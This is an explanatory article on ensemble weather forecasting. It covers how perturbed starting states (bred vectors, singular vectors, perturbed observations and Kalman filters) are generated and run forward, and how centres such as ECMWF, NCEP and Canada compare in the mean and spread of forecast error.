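# Ensemble Forecasting: Estimating the Mean and Spread of Weather Forecast Error

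## Why the size of a forecast error depends on the weather

In ensemble forecasting, a forecasting centre runs the same computer model of the atmosphere many times, starting each run from a slightly different estimate of the present weather. The average of the runs is the forecast of the expected weather, and their scatter about that average is a forecast of the error. Centres have used the method daily or almost daily since the 1990s, and now apply it to forecasts from a few days to several months ahead.

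Before ensemble forecasting, a centre issued one run from its best estimate of the present, and users could estimate its error only from the average error of past forecasts. That average does not show how much the error varies with the weather. Buizza (2018), in *Introduction to the special issue on “25 years of ensemble forecasting”*, recalls that forecasters using numerical models saw errors stay small for long periods in some situations, while in others even a one-day forecast went wrong. Forecasters use an ensemble to try to tell in advance which kind of situation they are in.

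### The model and its starting state

The physical laws for air in motion are partial differential equations, which describe a continuous fluid. A computer cannot hold a continuous fluid, so a weather model replaces it with a long but finite list of numbers: wind, temperature, humidity and so on, at every point of a three-dimensional mesh. Call the list **x** and its length N. The laws then become a system of N ordinary differential equations,

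d**x**/dt = F(**x**),

where F gives the rate of change of every number in the list from the present values of all of them. The computer works out F, moves the state forward by a short time step, works out F again for the new state, and carries on to the end of the forecast. Leutbecher and Palmer (2007), in *Ensemble Forecasting*, describe the ensemble model of that time at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European states run jointly. It had a mesh of about 50 kilometres, 62 layers and a time step of half an hour, so a ten-day forecast took 480 steps. They put N for the models of the day at between a million and a hundred million. By 2018, according to Buizza, the largest models had reached about ten billion.

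A forecast run usually starts from the analysis, the best estimate of the atmosphere's present state, which a forecasting centre makes by combining observations with a recent short forecast for the same moment. The analysis is never exact. Instruments have errors, observations cover some regions densely and others hardly at all, and the method for combining them with the short forecast relies on statistical assumptions that are only approximately true. The short forecast also carries the model's errors into the analysis, which is why Leutbecher and Palmer argue that errors in the starting state and errors in the model cannot really be separated in practice.

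A few terms recur from here on. The lead time is the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes. The control forecast is the single run from the unperturbed analysis. An ensemble member is one run of the set, usually from a perturbed starting state. Suppose that M members give the values f₁, f₂, …, f_M for one variable, at one place and one lead time. The ensemble mean is their average,

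m = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M) / M,

and the ensemble spread is their standard deviation about that average,

s = √{[(f₁ − m)² + (f₂ − m)² + … + (f_M − m)²] / M}.

If the five members of an ensemble forecast temperatures of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 degrees for a town on Thursday noon, the mean is 10 degrees and the spread is about 1.4 degrees. The ensemble's mean and spread are different for the next town, and different again for Friday.

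### Equal errors at the start, unequal errors later

The reason for expecting the spread to vary from day to day comes from the mathematics of nonlinear equations, and the standard illustration is very small. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied a drastically simplified model of convection, the overturning of a fluid layer that is warmer below than above. It has three variables. X measures the strength of the overturning, Y the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z the distortion of the vertical temperature profile. With the constants that Lorenz chose, the equations are

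dX/dt = −10X + 10Y
dY/dt = −XZ + 28X − Y
dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z.

The system has three steady states: rest, and steady overturning in either direction. All three are unstable. Lorenz's computed solution circles one of the overturning states in slowly widening loops, crosses to the other, makes one or more circuits there, and crosses back at irregular intervals, with no sign of repeating itself. Lorenz argued that in such bounded systems two states that differ imperceptibly may eventually become quite different, and concluded that precise forecasts for the sufficiently distant future are impossible unless the present is known exactly. In the 1963 paper, he left open how distant that was for the real atmosphere, writing that "conceivably it could be a few days or a few centuries."

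This property, sensitive dependence on the starting state, is famous. For ensemble forecasting a second property matters at least as much, namely that the sensitivity is itself uneven. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, gives the general argument in two lines. A small error **e** in the state grows according to

d**e**/dt = J(**x**) **e**,

where J, the Jacobian, is the table of the rates at which each component of F changes with each variable. If F were linear, J would be a fixed table of constants, and a given error would grow by the same amount whatever the weather. When F is nonlinear, J changes with **x**. In Lorenz's model an error in X feeds into Y at the rate 28 − Z, for example, so the same error has a different effect wherever Z is different.

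Small errors can grow much faster from some states than from others. Lorenz's equations for small disturbances give the growth rates near the steady states. The fastest-growing small error doubles in about 6 of Lorenz's time steps close to rest, but takes about 740 steps, or roughly a dozen circuits, close to steady overturning. The slow growth is visible in the numbers Lorenz printed, where the peak of Z is 1.7 above its steady value at step 107 and only 3.7 above it 744 steps later.

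In *Ensemble prediction*, Palmer, Buizza and colleagues run the Lorenz model forward from a small circle of starting states, whose radius represents the likely error of the analysis. They repeat this with circles of the same size elsewhere in the model's range of states. The outcome is highly predictable from some places and highly unpredictable from others. Forecast error whose expected size changes with the weather situation in this way is called state-dependent or, by many meteorologists, flow-dependent.

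Forecast errors can grow explosively on particular days, even well within the range at which forecasts are useful on average. Numerical experiments in the 1960s had suggested that this range was about two weeks for winter forecasts of single weather states. Palmer, who helped build the ECMWF ensemble and tells its history as a participant, reports that some colleagues wanted to spend nearly all the computer time on one forecast of the highest possible quality, believing that the occasional bad failures would eventually disappear. Palmer replies that a finer model may even make matters worse, because it resolves the instability responsible for the errors better. Palmer's example is the storm of October 1987, which struck southern England after a forecast had missed it. A single measure of error might have shown that the forecast for that day was likely to be poor, but forecasters would have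 had to look at the individual ensemble members to see that hurricane-force gusts were possible.

Hurricane Katrina is a clearer example of the spread changing. It made landfall near New Orleans at 12 UTC (noon, universal time) on 29 August 2005. Leutbecher and Palmer compare two consecutive ensemble forecasts of its track. In the ensemble from 00 UTC on 26 August, 84 hours before landfall, the members' tracks fanned out widely. In the ensemble from 12 UTC that day, 72 hours before landfall, they lay much closer together, and the hurricane's actual path ran close to where they were densest. A fixed allowance for error, based on the usual error of track forecasts at each lead time, would have shrunk only a little between the two forecasts.

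The comparison is less controlled than the one between circles in the Lorenz model, because the two ensembles started from different analyses and the second used twelve more hours of observations. One storm also cannot show whether the second ensemble's narrow spread was justified. An ensemble can be narrow even when the forecast is very uncertain, and it takes many cases to tell whether its spread is reliable. Katrina does illustrate that the estimated uncertainty can fall sharply from one forecast to the next.

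### From a probability distribution to a sample of runs

If the present state of the atmosphere is uncertain, it is natural to forecast a probability distribution. *Roots of ensemble forecasting* (Lewis, 2005) traces this idea to the early 1950s, when Eric Eady raised concerns about forecasts that ignored uncertainty in the initial state. Phillip Thompson and Lorenz later studied how far ahead such forecasts could reach.

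An exact equation for the distribution exists. Let ρ(**x**, t) be the probability density at time t, which is high for states that are likely and low for states that are not. Liouville's equation is

∂ρ/∂t + Σₖ ∂(ρ Fₖ)/∂xₖ = 0,

where the sum runs over all N variables. Ehrendorfer, in *The Liouville Equation in Atmospheric Predictability*, explains it by analogy with the conservation of mass. Imagine a cloud of possible atmospheres, each of which follows the model's equations. None can appear from nowhere and none can vanish, so the density in any small region of the space of states changes only because some of them drift in and others drift out. The equation contains everything there is to know about the uncertainty that grows out of an uncertain start.

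Ehrendorfer works through a case with one variable, dx/dt = x − x³, whose states move away from 0 and towards either +1 or −1. If the initial states follow a bell curve centred on 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 84 per cent of the probability lies above zero and ends up near +1, and the rest ends up near −1. The mean of the final distribution, about 0.7, falls between these two peaks, where there are hardly any states, so a correct mean can describe improbable weather.

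With one variable the calculation takes a few lines of code, but it becomes much harder with more variables because ρ depends on all N of them at once. Tabulating ρ with only ten values for each variable takes 10 numbers when N is 1, 1,000 when N is 3, and 10¹⁰⁰ when N is 100. Leutbecher and Palmer already call the numerical solution impractical when N is 100, and weather models have at least ten thousand times as many variables. Ehrendorfer gives a formula for ρ at any chosen point, which avoids the table, but using it requires tracing the model's path between that point and its origin. Repeating this for every point of interest means running the model many times.

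Edward Epstein tried to get by with less than the whole distribution. Epstein (1969), in *Stochastic dynamic prediction*, kept the deterministic laws, made the initial state probabilistic, and sought approximate solutions. The scheme evolves the mean, the variances and the covariances directly. Ehrendorfer shows what happens with a single variable that obeys dx/dt = ax² + bx + c. If μ is the mean of the distribution, σ² its variance and θ its third moment (a measure of lopsidedness), then

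dμ/dt = aμ² + bμ + c + aσ²
dσ²/dt = (4aμ + 2b)σ² + 2aθ.

The first equation is the model's own equation plus a term in the variance, so even with a perfect model, a single run from the best estimate of the current state does not generally follow the mean of the distribution. In the second equation, the variance is multiplied by 4aμ + 2b. Because this factor contains the mean μ, the same uncertainty grows at different rates in different states. This dependence on the state disappears if the model is linear (a = 0).

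Forecasting the mean requires the variance, forecasting the variance requires θ, and the equation for θ contains a fourth moment. For a nonlinear model this chain never ends, so Epstein had to cut it off with an assumption about the higher moments. In a small set of equations, his method gave significantly smaller mean square errors than single forecasts but required considerably more calculation. For a full weather model, the amount of calculation is prohibitive. A model with ten million variables has some 50 trillion distinct variances and covariances. A lecturer at an ECMWF seminar on the history of the subject considered this growth with the square of the number of variables a worse obstacle than the missing moments.

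In 1974, C. E. Leith proposed Monte Carlo forecasting, which draws a limited number of starting states at random from the initial distribution and runs the ordinary model from each. The average of the runs approximates the mean that Epstein's equations were meant to calculate, and their scatter approximates the variance. The method needs no table of ρ or assumption about higher moments, because every member obeys the full nonlinear equations. An ensemble of M members requires M runs of an existing model. The sampling error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, however many variables the model has, and Leith's calculations suggested that around ten members could give a good ensemble mean. According to Leutbecher and Palmer, Lorenz had envisaged this approach in the 1960s.

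Textbook Monte Carlo assumes a known distribution to draw from, but the distribution of analysis errors can only be estimated. A forecasting centre therefore has to decide what a plausible wrong analysis looks like before it can generate any.

Computers and methods took nearly two decades to catch up. In November 1985 the British Met Office began a real-time experiment in predicting a month ahead, using seven forecasts started from successive analyses twelve hours apart. ECMWF began running operational ensembles for up to ten days ahead at the end of 1992. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction did so at about the same time, with a different way of perturbing the initial state. The first ECMWF system had 33 members and a grid spacing of about 210 kilometres, and ran three times a week.

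### The method in four steps

Today's ensembles are larger and finer, but the procedure is still recognisably Leith's.

1. Perturb. The centre makes a set of alternative starting states by adding small changes to the analysis. Together they should represent the states that the atmosphere might really be in, given what the observations leave open.
2. Integrate. The centre runs the model forward from each starting state. At any lead time, the members are then a sample from the forecast distribution, the one that Liouville's equation would give if anyone could solve it.
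3. Average. For each place, variable and lead time, the ensemble mean estimates the centre of that distribution, which is the expected value of the weather given what was known at the start.
4. Take the standard deviation. The spread estimates the width of the distribution, and hence the typical size of the error of the ensemble mean in this particular weather situation.

In the example of the town on Thursday, the spread of 1.4 degrees estimates the typical error of the ensemble mean over many forecasts with about that spread. Over those forecasts, the root-mean-square error of the mean (the square root of its average squared error) should also be about 1.4 degrees. This holds only if the real atmosphere behaves like one more member, drawn from the same distribution as the others. The error on a single day may be smaller or larger than 1.4 degrees. If the mean is 10, Thursday's temperature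 may turn out to be exactly 10, or it may be 13.

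## How the starting states are perturbed

A forecasting centre wants its perturbations to resemble the unknown error of the analysis in size and pattern. Ideally, they would be a random sample of the errors the analysis might have.

The errors are small by everyday standards. In the 2007 ECMWF ensemble, according to Leutbecher and Palmer, the temperature perturbations had a standard deviation of about half a degree, with peaks of about 2 degrees where the weather was most active. The pattern of a perturbation is harder to get right than its size. A perturbation is a list of changes to all N numbers in the state, so it has a direction in N-dimensional space. N is about a billion in ECMWF's current model, and 50 perturbed members can explore at most 50 independent directions.

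Forecasters have disagreed since the 1990s about how to choose perturbations for so few members. The Canadian weather service chose to draw at random from the whole estimated distribution of analysis errors, including patterns that soon die away. ECMWF and the US centre, NCEP, chose patterns that grow fast, because these will make up most of the forecast error a few days later. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) gives the main reason for being selective. If forecasts started from a few random draws stay close together, the weather may be predictable, or the draws may have missed the one pattern that would have grown. Hamill, Snyder and Morss (2000), in *A Comparison of Probabilistic Forecasts from Bred, Singular-Vector, and Perturbed Observation Ensembles*, argue that the perturbations should represent only uncertainty about the starting state. Patterns picked for their growth are not a random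 sample of analysis errors, so their initial spread may not match the spread of those errors.

### Bred vectors

Zoltan Toth and Eugenia Kalnay devised NCEP's original method, breeding, which is based on an argument about how errors build up in the analysis. Each analysis corrects a short forecast started from the previous analysis, and the correction removes part of every error. In the next forecast, the growing errors grow again and the decaying ones shrink further. After many rounds, the remaining error should consist largely of growing patterns.

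Breeding imitates this cycle with pairs of model runs:

1. Add a small random perturbation to the analysis.
2. Run the model for 6 to 24 hours from both the perturbed and the unperturbed state.
3. Subtract one result from the other.
4. Shrink the difference until it is as large as a typical analysis error, keeping its pattern.
5. Add the shrunken difference to the next analysis and go back to step 2.

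Suppose a typical analysis error in the height of the 500 hPa surface is 10 metres. (This is the height at which the pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 kilometres up, and meteorologists routinely map it to show the large-scale flow.) If a difference of 10 metres has grown to 16 metres after 12 hours, the centre multiplies the whole pattern by 10/16 and repeats the process. After several rounds the original random pattern has gone, and the difference, now called a bred vector, contains whatever the recent flow has amplified. Toth, in *NCEP Ensemble Forecast Systems*, explains that the shrinking simulates the effect of observations.

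Breeding takes almost no extra computation, since the ensemble forecasts supply the differences for the next round. Buizza, Houtekamer and colleagues describe how NCEP ran it in 2002 in *A Comparison of the ECMWF, MSC, and NCEP Global Ensemble Prediction Systems*. Five independent cycles, each started long before from a different random pattern, produced five bred vectors. NCEP added each vector to the analysis and also subtracted it, giving ten members. The shrinking factor varied by region so that the perturbations stayed larger where the analysis was usually less certain.

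One drawback of this shortcut is that rescaling changes only the overall amplitude of the perturbations, whereas real observations correct large-scale errors better than small-scale ones. The amplitude also comes from a map of typical errors, so the ensemble starts with much the same spread after a good analysis as after a poor one. NCEP set the amplitude somewhat above the estimated analysis error to compensate for model errors that the ensemble did not otherwise represent. According to Buizza and colleagues, this slightly worsened the forecasts for the first days and improved the later ones.

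Separate breeding cycles also tend to produce the same few patterns. Wei and Toth (2003), in *A New Measure of Ensemble Performance*, tested for this with 30 days of forecasts from April 2001. They correlated the pattern of each member's perturbation with that of the actual forecast error, and then with those of the other members. In a good ensemble the two correlations match, because the truth differs from each member as much as the members differ from one another. The NCEP members resembled each other too closely, especially at smaller scales. Enlarging all the perturbations by the same factor would increase the spread at every point but would not make their patterns less alike.

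### Singular vectors

Bred vectors contain the errors that have grown in the recent past. ECMWF instead looked for the perturbations that will grow most in the next two days. Small errors obey a linear equation, so there is a table of numbers M, different for each weather situation, that turns any small perturbation **v** of the starting state into the perturbation M**v** at the end of the period. The growth of **v** is the ratio

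s = ‖M**v**‖_f / ‖**v**‖_i,

where ‖ ‖_i measures the size of a perturbation at the start and ‖ ‖_f its size at the end. The first singular vector is the perturbation with the largest possible s. The second has the largest s among all the perturbations that are orthogonal to the first, and so on.

The two measures, or norms, do different jobs. The final norm, ‖**w**‖_f² = **w**ᵀD**w**, puts errors in wind, temperature and pressure on one scale, so that the centre can say which forecast error is larger. The initial norm should express how likely a perturbation is. If C₀ is the estimated covariance matrix of the analysis errors, then

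‖**v**‖_i² = **v**ᵀC₀⁻¹**v**

gives equal size to perturbations that are equally probable under a bell-shaped distribution. Maximising s leads to the eigenvalue problem

MᵀDM**v** = s²C₀⁻¹**v**.

The choice of initial norm can greatly change which perturbation grows fastest. Suppose a model has two variables, a and b, and two days of weather turn an error (a, b) into (a + 3b, b). If errors in a and b are equally large in the analysis, the fastest-growing perturbation of length 1 is (0.29, 0.96), which becomes (3.16, 0.96) and has length 3.3. It starts mostly as an error in b and ends mostly as an error in a, so the pattern that causes a forecast error may look quite unlike the error itself. If the observations instead determine b ten times as accurately as a, large errors in b are very improbable, and the fastest-growing perturbation is (0.96, 0.03), which reaches a length of only 1.04.

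Nobody can write out M for a weather model, so ECMWF uses two auxiliary programs. One runs a small perturbation forward in time, and the other, the adjoint, runs backward to apply the transposed table Mᵀ. An iterative algorithm alternates between them to find the leading singular vectors. To limit the computation, ECMWF does this on a grid with a spacing of about 300 kilometres. The calculation covers a 48-hour window. The linear approximation holds for one or two days at large scales, so it would fail over a much longer window, while a much shorter one would favour perturbations that do not keep growing later in the forecast.

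The centre then makes each perturbation by multiplying the singular vectors by random numbers from a bell curve and adding up the results. It discards random numbers more than three standard deviations from zero, since very large perturbations could make the model run unstable. In 2026 ECMWF still uses the leading 50 singular vectors for each hemisphere outside the tropics, and five more for each area around a tropical cyclone. It does separate calculations for the two hemispheres because otherwise most of the singular vectors would lie in the winter hemisphere, where perturbations grow faster.

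Some of the evidence for singular-vector perturbations comes from individual cases. ECMWF cites Rabier and colleagues, who found that adjusting the analysis in the directions to which the two-day error was most sensitive could dramatically improve some forecasts that had failed badly. These directions lay largely among the leading singular vectors. In a case that Mureau and colleagues studied, singular-vector perturbations captured a change to blocking, in which a stationary high diverts the usual westerly winds, but random perturbations did not.

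However, the calculation accounts for analysis errors only crudely. In place of C₀⁻¹, ECMWF uses total energy, the same measure as at the end of the window. In this norm, a temperature error of 1 degree counts as much as a wind error of about 1.8 metres per second, and the weighting is the same over well-observed continents and sparsely observed oceans. ECMWF has tried a norm based on the statistics of its own analysis system, which is better in theory, but Leutbecher and Palmer report that it did not improve the probability forecasts.

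The perturbations can also miss whole regions. Singular vectors for the entire tropics grew far faster in the linearized model than in the full model, so ECMWF perturbed the tropics only around cyclones. In 2002 its ensemble had almost no initial spread between the equator and 30°N. The singular vectors also left out the slower, larger-scale part of the analysis error. From 1998 ECMWF represented this part by adding singular vectors from two days earlier, evolved over the 48 hours since.

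The amplitude of the perturbations is the weakest point of the method. ECMWF divides a constant, γ, by the average size of the singular vectors relative to the estimated analysis error, and uses the result as the width of the bell curve. It chooses γ by trial and error to give the ensemble adequate spread, so the agreement between spread and error is partly a result of this tuning. In 2007 γ was 0.020 outside the tropics and 0.030 for cyclones, and in 2026 it is 0.0175 for both.

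### Perturbed observations and the ensemble Kalman filter

Houtekamer and colleagues in Canada avoided choosing directions altogether. They ran the whole cycle of forecast and correction several times in parallel and gave each run different errors:

1. Make a short forecast from each member's previous analysis.
2. For each member, add random numbers to the observations, as large as the observations' own estimated errors.
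3. Correct each member's short forecast with its own altered observations, which gives that member a new analysis.

It may seem odd to spoil good observations. The reason is visible with a single temperature. Let the short forecast f have error variance B and the observation y have error variance R. The best correction is

a = f + K(y − f), with K = B/(B + R),

and the error variance of the analysis a is (1 − K)²B + K²R. If B and R are both 1, then K is ½ and the analysis has variance ½. Now take an ensemble of short forecasts with variance 1 and correct them all with the same y. Each deviation from the mean halves, and the variance drops to ¼, which is only half of what it should be. Independent noise of variance 1 in each member's copy of y contributes the missing ¼.

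The formula uses B, the error variance of the short forecast, which for a full model is an enormous matrix of variances and covariances. Many analysis systems use a fixed estimate of B. An ensemble Kalman filter estimates it from the scatter of the short forecasts, so it changes with the weather. A small ensemble gives a poor estimate. With 50 members, two unrelated quantities will typically have a sample correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative, and an observation in Spain would then wrongly alter the analysis over Japan. Forecasters therefore suppress correlations over long distances. This is called localisation.

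The first Canadian version, from 1996, used a fixed background-error covariance matrix, B. Buizza and colleagues report that the Canadian service multiplied the perturbations by 1.8 to make up for model errors that the system did not represent well enough. Pellerin, Charron and colleagues date the end of the independent assimilation cycles to January 2005, and Houtekamer (2007) describes an ensemble Kalman filter in daily operation.

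The ensemble transform Kalman filter reaches the same variance without random noise. In the one-temperature example, the centre calculates one analysis for the mean and then multiplies every member's deviation by √(1 − K), about 0.71, which reduces the variance from 1 to exactly ½. With many variables, the factor becomes a small matrix with one row and one column per member, and each new perturbation is a weighted combination of the old ones. Leutbecher and Palmer regard this as a refinement of breeding that replaces the fixed shrinking factor with a calculation involving the actual observations.

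This filter takes very little computation, and the UK Met Office was using it for its ensemble in 2007. In its basic form it does not allow localisation, so a centre can use it to generate the perturbations but not the analysis. Each new perturbation is a mixture of the old ones, which limits the new set to the few directions the ensemble already contains. When NCEP tried the method, ten members were too few to reflect the uneven coverage of the observing network. NCEP later replaced breeding with a related transform that kept the regional rescaling.

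### Ensembles of data assimilations

Since June 2010, ECMWF has combined singular vectors with an ensemble of data assimilations, which replaced the two-day-old singular vectors. Data assimilation means making an analysis. ECMWF's usual method, 4D-Var, searches for the starting state from which the model best fits both the short forecast and all the observations in a window of several hours. The ensemble repeats this calculation 50 times, each time with different noise added to the observations and random changes to the model. It follows the same logic as the Canadian perturbed observations but uses ECMWF's own analysis method.

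If ECMWF represented every source of error accurately, these 50 analyses would be the desired random sample and no other perturbations would be necessary. Its own experiments indicate that they are not yet such a sample, so it adds singular-vector perturbations to those from the assimilations. Its reasoning is that the assimilations contain errors that have grown in the past, while the singular vectors contain structures likely to dominate the forecast error from about the second day. In the view of Hamill and colleagues, however, too little spread from a sound sampling method means that the model has errors of its own or that the centre has left some part of the starting state unperturbed.

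One known weakness of methods that perturb observations is that they all rely on assumed observation errors. The added noise is right only if the real errors are as large and as independent of each other as the centre believes. Leutbecher and Palmer cite a study of winds that forecasters infer from the movement of clouds and other features in satellite images. Outside the tropics, the errors of these winds were correlated over distances of up to about 800 kilometres, with a correlation of 0.2 at 200 to 300 kilometres.

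The average of ten observations with independent errors has 10 per cent of the error variance of a single observation, but if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, it has 28 per cent. A forecasting centre that wrongly assumed independence would give too much weight to the average and too little variance to its perturbations. At the time, most centres did not represent such correlations, and nobody had good estimates of them for satellite measurements of radiation.

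### Centring the ensemble on the analysis

A small set of random perturbations almost never averages to zero. Its mean shifts the whole ensemble away from the analysis, which makes the ensemble mean worse than the control forecast for the first few days. The simplest fix is to use each perturbation twice, once added to the analysis and once subtracted from it. NCEP did this with bred vectors, and ECMWF with singular vectors.

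An ensemble of data assimilations has a centre of its own, so forecasters have to move it. Let x_c be the main analysis, x_j the analysis of member j, and x̄ the average of all the members' analyses. The starting state of member j is

x_c + (x_j − x̄).

Leutbecher, Lock and colleagues explain in *Improving mesoscale aspects in the ensemble forecast initial conditions* that moving the ensemble members onto the main analysis makes ECMWF's probability forecasts more skilful, because that analysis is newer and better. The perturbed assimilations use a configuration that needs less computing than the main analysis, and they finish too late for the forecast they are meant to start. ECMWF therefore has to use six-hour forecasts from the previous set, which lack the latest six hours of observations.

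Recentring the ensemble on the main analysis can also distort the weather in individual members. Each starting state is x_j + (x_c − x̄), where x_j is the original member, x_c is the main analysis and x̄ is the average of the original members. When there is a tropical cyclone, the term in brackets contains the sharp low pressure of the main analysis minus the blurred low of the average. If a member's cyclone lies some distance from the one in the main analysis, adding this term can leave pieces of two cyclones in one state. In the starting states for Cyclone Freddy on 17 February 2023, roughly a third of the 50 members had badly deformed storms, some with two centres. Neither the main analysis nor the original members had contained these deformations, which vanished within the first 24 hours of the forecast.

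The problem became more noticeable when ECMWF refined the grid of its assimilations from 18 to 9 kilometres. Since 12 May 2026 the centre has applied the shift only to features with wavelengths longer than about 250 kilometres and left smaller ones unchanged in each member. With this method, none of the 50 Freddy members showed a major deformation. Filtering out more of the shift made the forecasts less skilful because too little of the newer analysis was kept, while filtering out much less left the artefacts in place. Leutbecher and colleagues found that the new scheme changed the quality of the probability forecasts for 500 hPa height by less than half a per cent, so its benefit is more realistic storms in the starting states.

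### What the comparisons found

The methods are hard to compare because each centre has its own model, analysis and number of members. Hamill and colleagues removed these differences by using a simplified model of the large-scale flow in a channel 16,000 kilometres long and 8,000 wide. One long run of the model served as the truth. The forecasts used the same model, so only the starting states could cause errors. Every 12 hours an assimilation scheme received simulated balloon soundings, with realistic errors, from two thirds of the channel. The remaining third represented an ocean without observations.

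They made five-day, 25-member forecasts from 20 starting dates spaced four days apart. The bred and singular-vector ensembles were centred on a control analysis, as in practice. They ran the perturbed-observation ensemble in two versions, one with its own centre and one shifted onto the control analysis. They used the Brier score to evaluate the forecast probability of winds above 60 metres per second in the middle of the model atmosphere. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better.

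| Starting states | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed observations | 0.0215 | 0.0502 | 0.0920 |
| Perturbed observations, moved to the control analysis | 0.0280 | 0.0603 | 0.102 |
| Bred vectors | 0.0290 | 0.0615 | 0.104 |
| Singular vectors | 0.0274 | 0.0636 | 0.104 |

(The published table gives the last three values for day 5 as 0.0102 and 0.0104, evidently misprints.)

In tests by Hamill and colleagues, the perturbed-observation ensemble performed significantly better than the bred and singular-vector ensembles at every lead time. Most of this advantage disappeared when they centred the ensemble on the control analysis, and what remained was not statistically significant. The ensemble had originally started from a better centre, because the average of its 25 perturbed analyses was usually closer to the truth than the control analysis. At ECMWF and in Canada, by contrast,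 the main analysis is better than the average of the perturbed analyses, and centring on it helps.

The method had a second advantage, which remained after the move. The perturbed-observation members were spread more widely on days when the analysis was poorer. The bred and singular-vector ensembles started with a fixed size, and their spread initially gave no indication of the error on a given day. It became usefully related to the error only by day 5 of the forecast. By then the truth also fell about equally often at every rank among the members in all the ensembles, whereas on days 1 and 3 it had fallen outside the range of the bred and singular-vector members too often.

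The experiment favoured perturbed observations in several ways. The model was perfect, the observation errors were exactly known, and the third of the channel without observations made the analysis error vary more from day to day than it does in practice. Hamill and colleagues also approximated the singular vectors from 200 small perturbations, which made them noisy for the first two days. An earlier, similar experiment by Houtekamer and Derome, with a coarser model, found little difference between the ensemble means from the three methods. They recommended breeding because it was the easiest to set up.

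Buizza and colleagues compared the real ensembles of ECMWF, Canada and NCEP over May, June and July 2002. They took ten members from each and verified their forecasts of 500 hPa height between 20°N and 80°N against each centre's own analysis. ECMWF's ensemble performed best on most measures. NCEP's was competitive for the first few days, and Canada's was competitive towards day ten.

That ranking is weak evidence about the perturbations, because ECMWF also had the best control forecast. When Buizza and colleagues measured only how well the pattern of the perturbations matched the pattern of the errors, as Wei and Toth had done, ECMWF lost its lead. Over North America and Europe, the best combination of NCEP's ten bred perturbations accounted for about 38 to 53 per cent of the error variance at 12 to 24 hours, against 25 to 40 per cent for the other two centres. At the global scale Canada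 did best, perhaps because it used several different models. Buizza and colleagues concluded that ECMWF's superiority probably came mainly from its analysis and its model. They proposed a controlled test in which one centre runs all three kinds of perturbation in its own system.

Their maps also indicate that the choice of perturbations matters mainly in the first two days. At the start, ECMWF's ensemble had its largest spread over the Atlantic, NCEP's over the Pacific, and Canada's over the Arctic, where observations are scarce. ECMWF's initial perturbations were on average half as large as the others'. After two days of forecast, the areas of large spread largely coincided, and ECMWF's spread had caught up in size. The flow amplifies only a limited number of patterns, and the rest of each perturbation decays or turns towards them. In Wei and Toth's test, the best combinations of NCEP's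 perturbations explained more of the error than ECMWF's for two to three days, and about as much after that.

The perturbation method therefore affects the pattern of the spread most in the first two days of the forecast and rather little after about day 5. A better centre can help for longer, as in the channel experiment, where the unmoved ensemble still had a clear advantage on day 5. Some differences may also persist at particular scales. Ma, Feng and Pu (2026) studied the US ensemble in *Performance and regime of ensemble perturbations in sampling initial and forecast errors* and found that how well the perturbations represent errors differs between large and small scales throughout the forecast. They linked this difference to the much smaller number of independent patterns at large scales.

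### Methods in use in 2026

The centres increasingly derive their perturbations from data assimilation. ECMWF combines perturbations from 50 data assimilations with singular vectors. The US ensemble, the Global Ensemble Forecast System, no longer uses breeding. According to *GEFSv13 updates* (Fu and Barton, 2025), its version 12 takes the perturbations from six-hour forecasts started from the previous cycle of an ensemble Kalman filter. Version 13 is to use the filter's analyses from the current cycle, so that the perturbations reflect the newest observations. Fu and Barton aimed to introduce version 13 in fiscal year 2026, but the National Weather Service's *Upgrade of the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS) to Version 12.3.20* (2026) shows that version 12 was still running on 15 June.

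In 2020 the German ensemble also took its starting states from a Kalman filter (Denhard, 2020). This was a local ensemble transform filter, which avoids spurious long-range correlations by making a separate calculation for each region with the observations nearby. Denhard was nevertheless looking for a way to add singular vectors for the first days of the forecast, using the filter's own short forecasts to reduce the computation they need.

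## Running the members forward to each lead time

Once the starting states are ready, a supercomputer can run the members side by side, because they exchange no information on the way.

### One forecast cycle at ECMWF

ECMWF starts a new ensemble four times a day. According to *Medium Range Ensemble*, a page of its guide for forecasters, the runs from 00 and 12 UTC reach 15 days ahead and those from 06 and 18 UTC reach 6 days. Each ensemble has 50 perturbed members and a control forecast, with a grid spacing of about 9 kilometres and 137 vertical levels. The model also computes ocean currents, sea ice and waves, and exchanges heat, water and momentum between the atmosphere and the ocean every hour.

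A grid with 9-kilometre spacing divides the atmosphere into more than six million columns of air. ECMWF uses a time step of 7.5 minutes, so one member takes 2,880 steps to reach day 15, and the whole ensemble takes almost 147,000. ECMWF's open data include fields only every 3 hours up to hour 144, or one step in 24, and every 6 hours from there to hour 360, or one step in 48. Forecasters using these data can compute a mean and a spread only at those times, or for quantities that the model accumulates between them, such as rainfall.

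The control forecast runs on the same grid as the perturbed members, but its initial conditions and physics are unperturbed. Averaged over many forecasts, it is more accurate than any single perturbed member. If the analysis has error variance V, adding an independent perturbation of variance V raises the error variance at the start to 2V, so the typical starting error is about 1.4 times as large. A perturbed member may still be more accurate on a given day. Until recently, ECMWF presented the unperturbed run as a separate high-resolution forecast called HRES. ECMWF declared that name obsolete in its *Forecaster User Guide* in May 2026 and asks users to treat the run as one of 51 members.

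For longer lead times, ECMWF runs a separate ensemble every day at 00 UTC. Its 100 perturbed members and one control member run for 46 days on a grid of about 36 kilometres, with a time step of 20 minutes.

The centre also reruns the current model for the same calendar dates in each of the previous 20 years, with 11 members each time, to learn what weather the model itself produces in that season. For the 15-day system it does this every fourth day. Each date requires 220 runs, which averages about 55 a day, slightly more than one complete ensemble.

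### The US, Canadian and UK systems

| System in 2026 | Members in one run | Grid spacing | Runs per day | Forecast length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, medium range | 50 + control | 9 km | 4 | 15 days (6 days from 06 and 18 UTC) |
| ECMWF, sub-seasonal | 100 + control | 36 km | 1 | 46 days |
| US | 30 + control | 25 km | 4 | 16 days (35 days from 00 UTC) |
| Canada | 20 + control | 25 km | 2 | 16 days (39 days on Mondays and Thursdays) |
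| UK, global | 17 + control | 20 km | 4 | 10 days |
| UK, regional | 3 | 2.2 km | 24 | 5 days |

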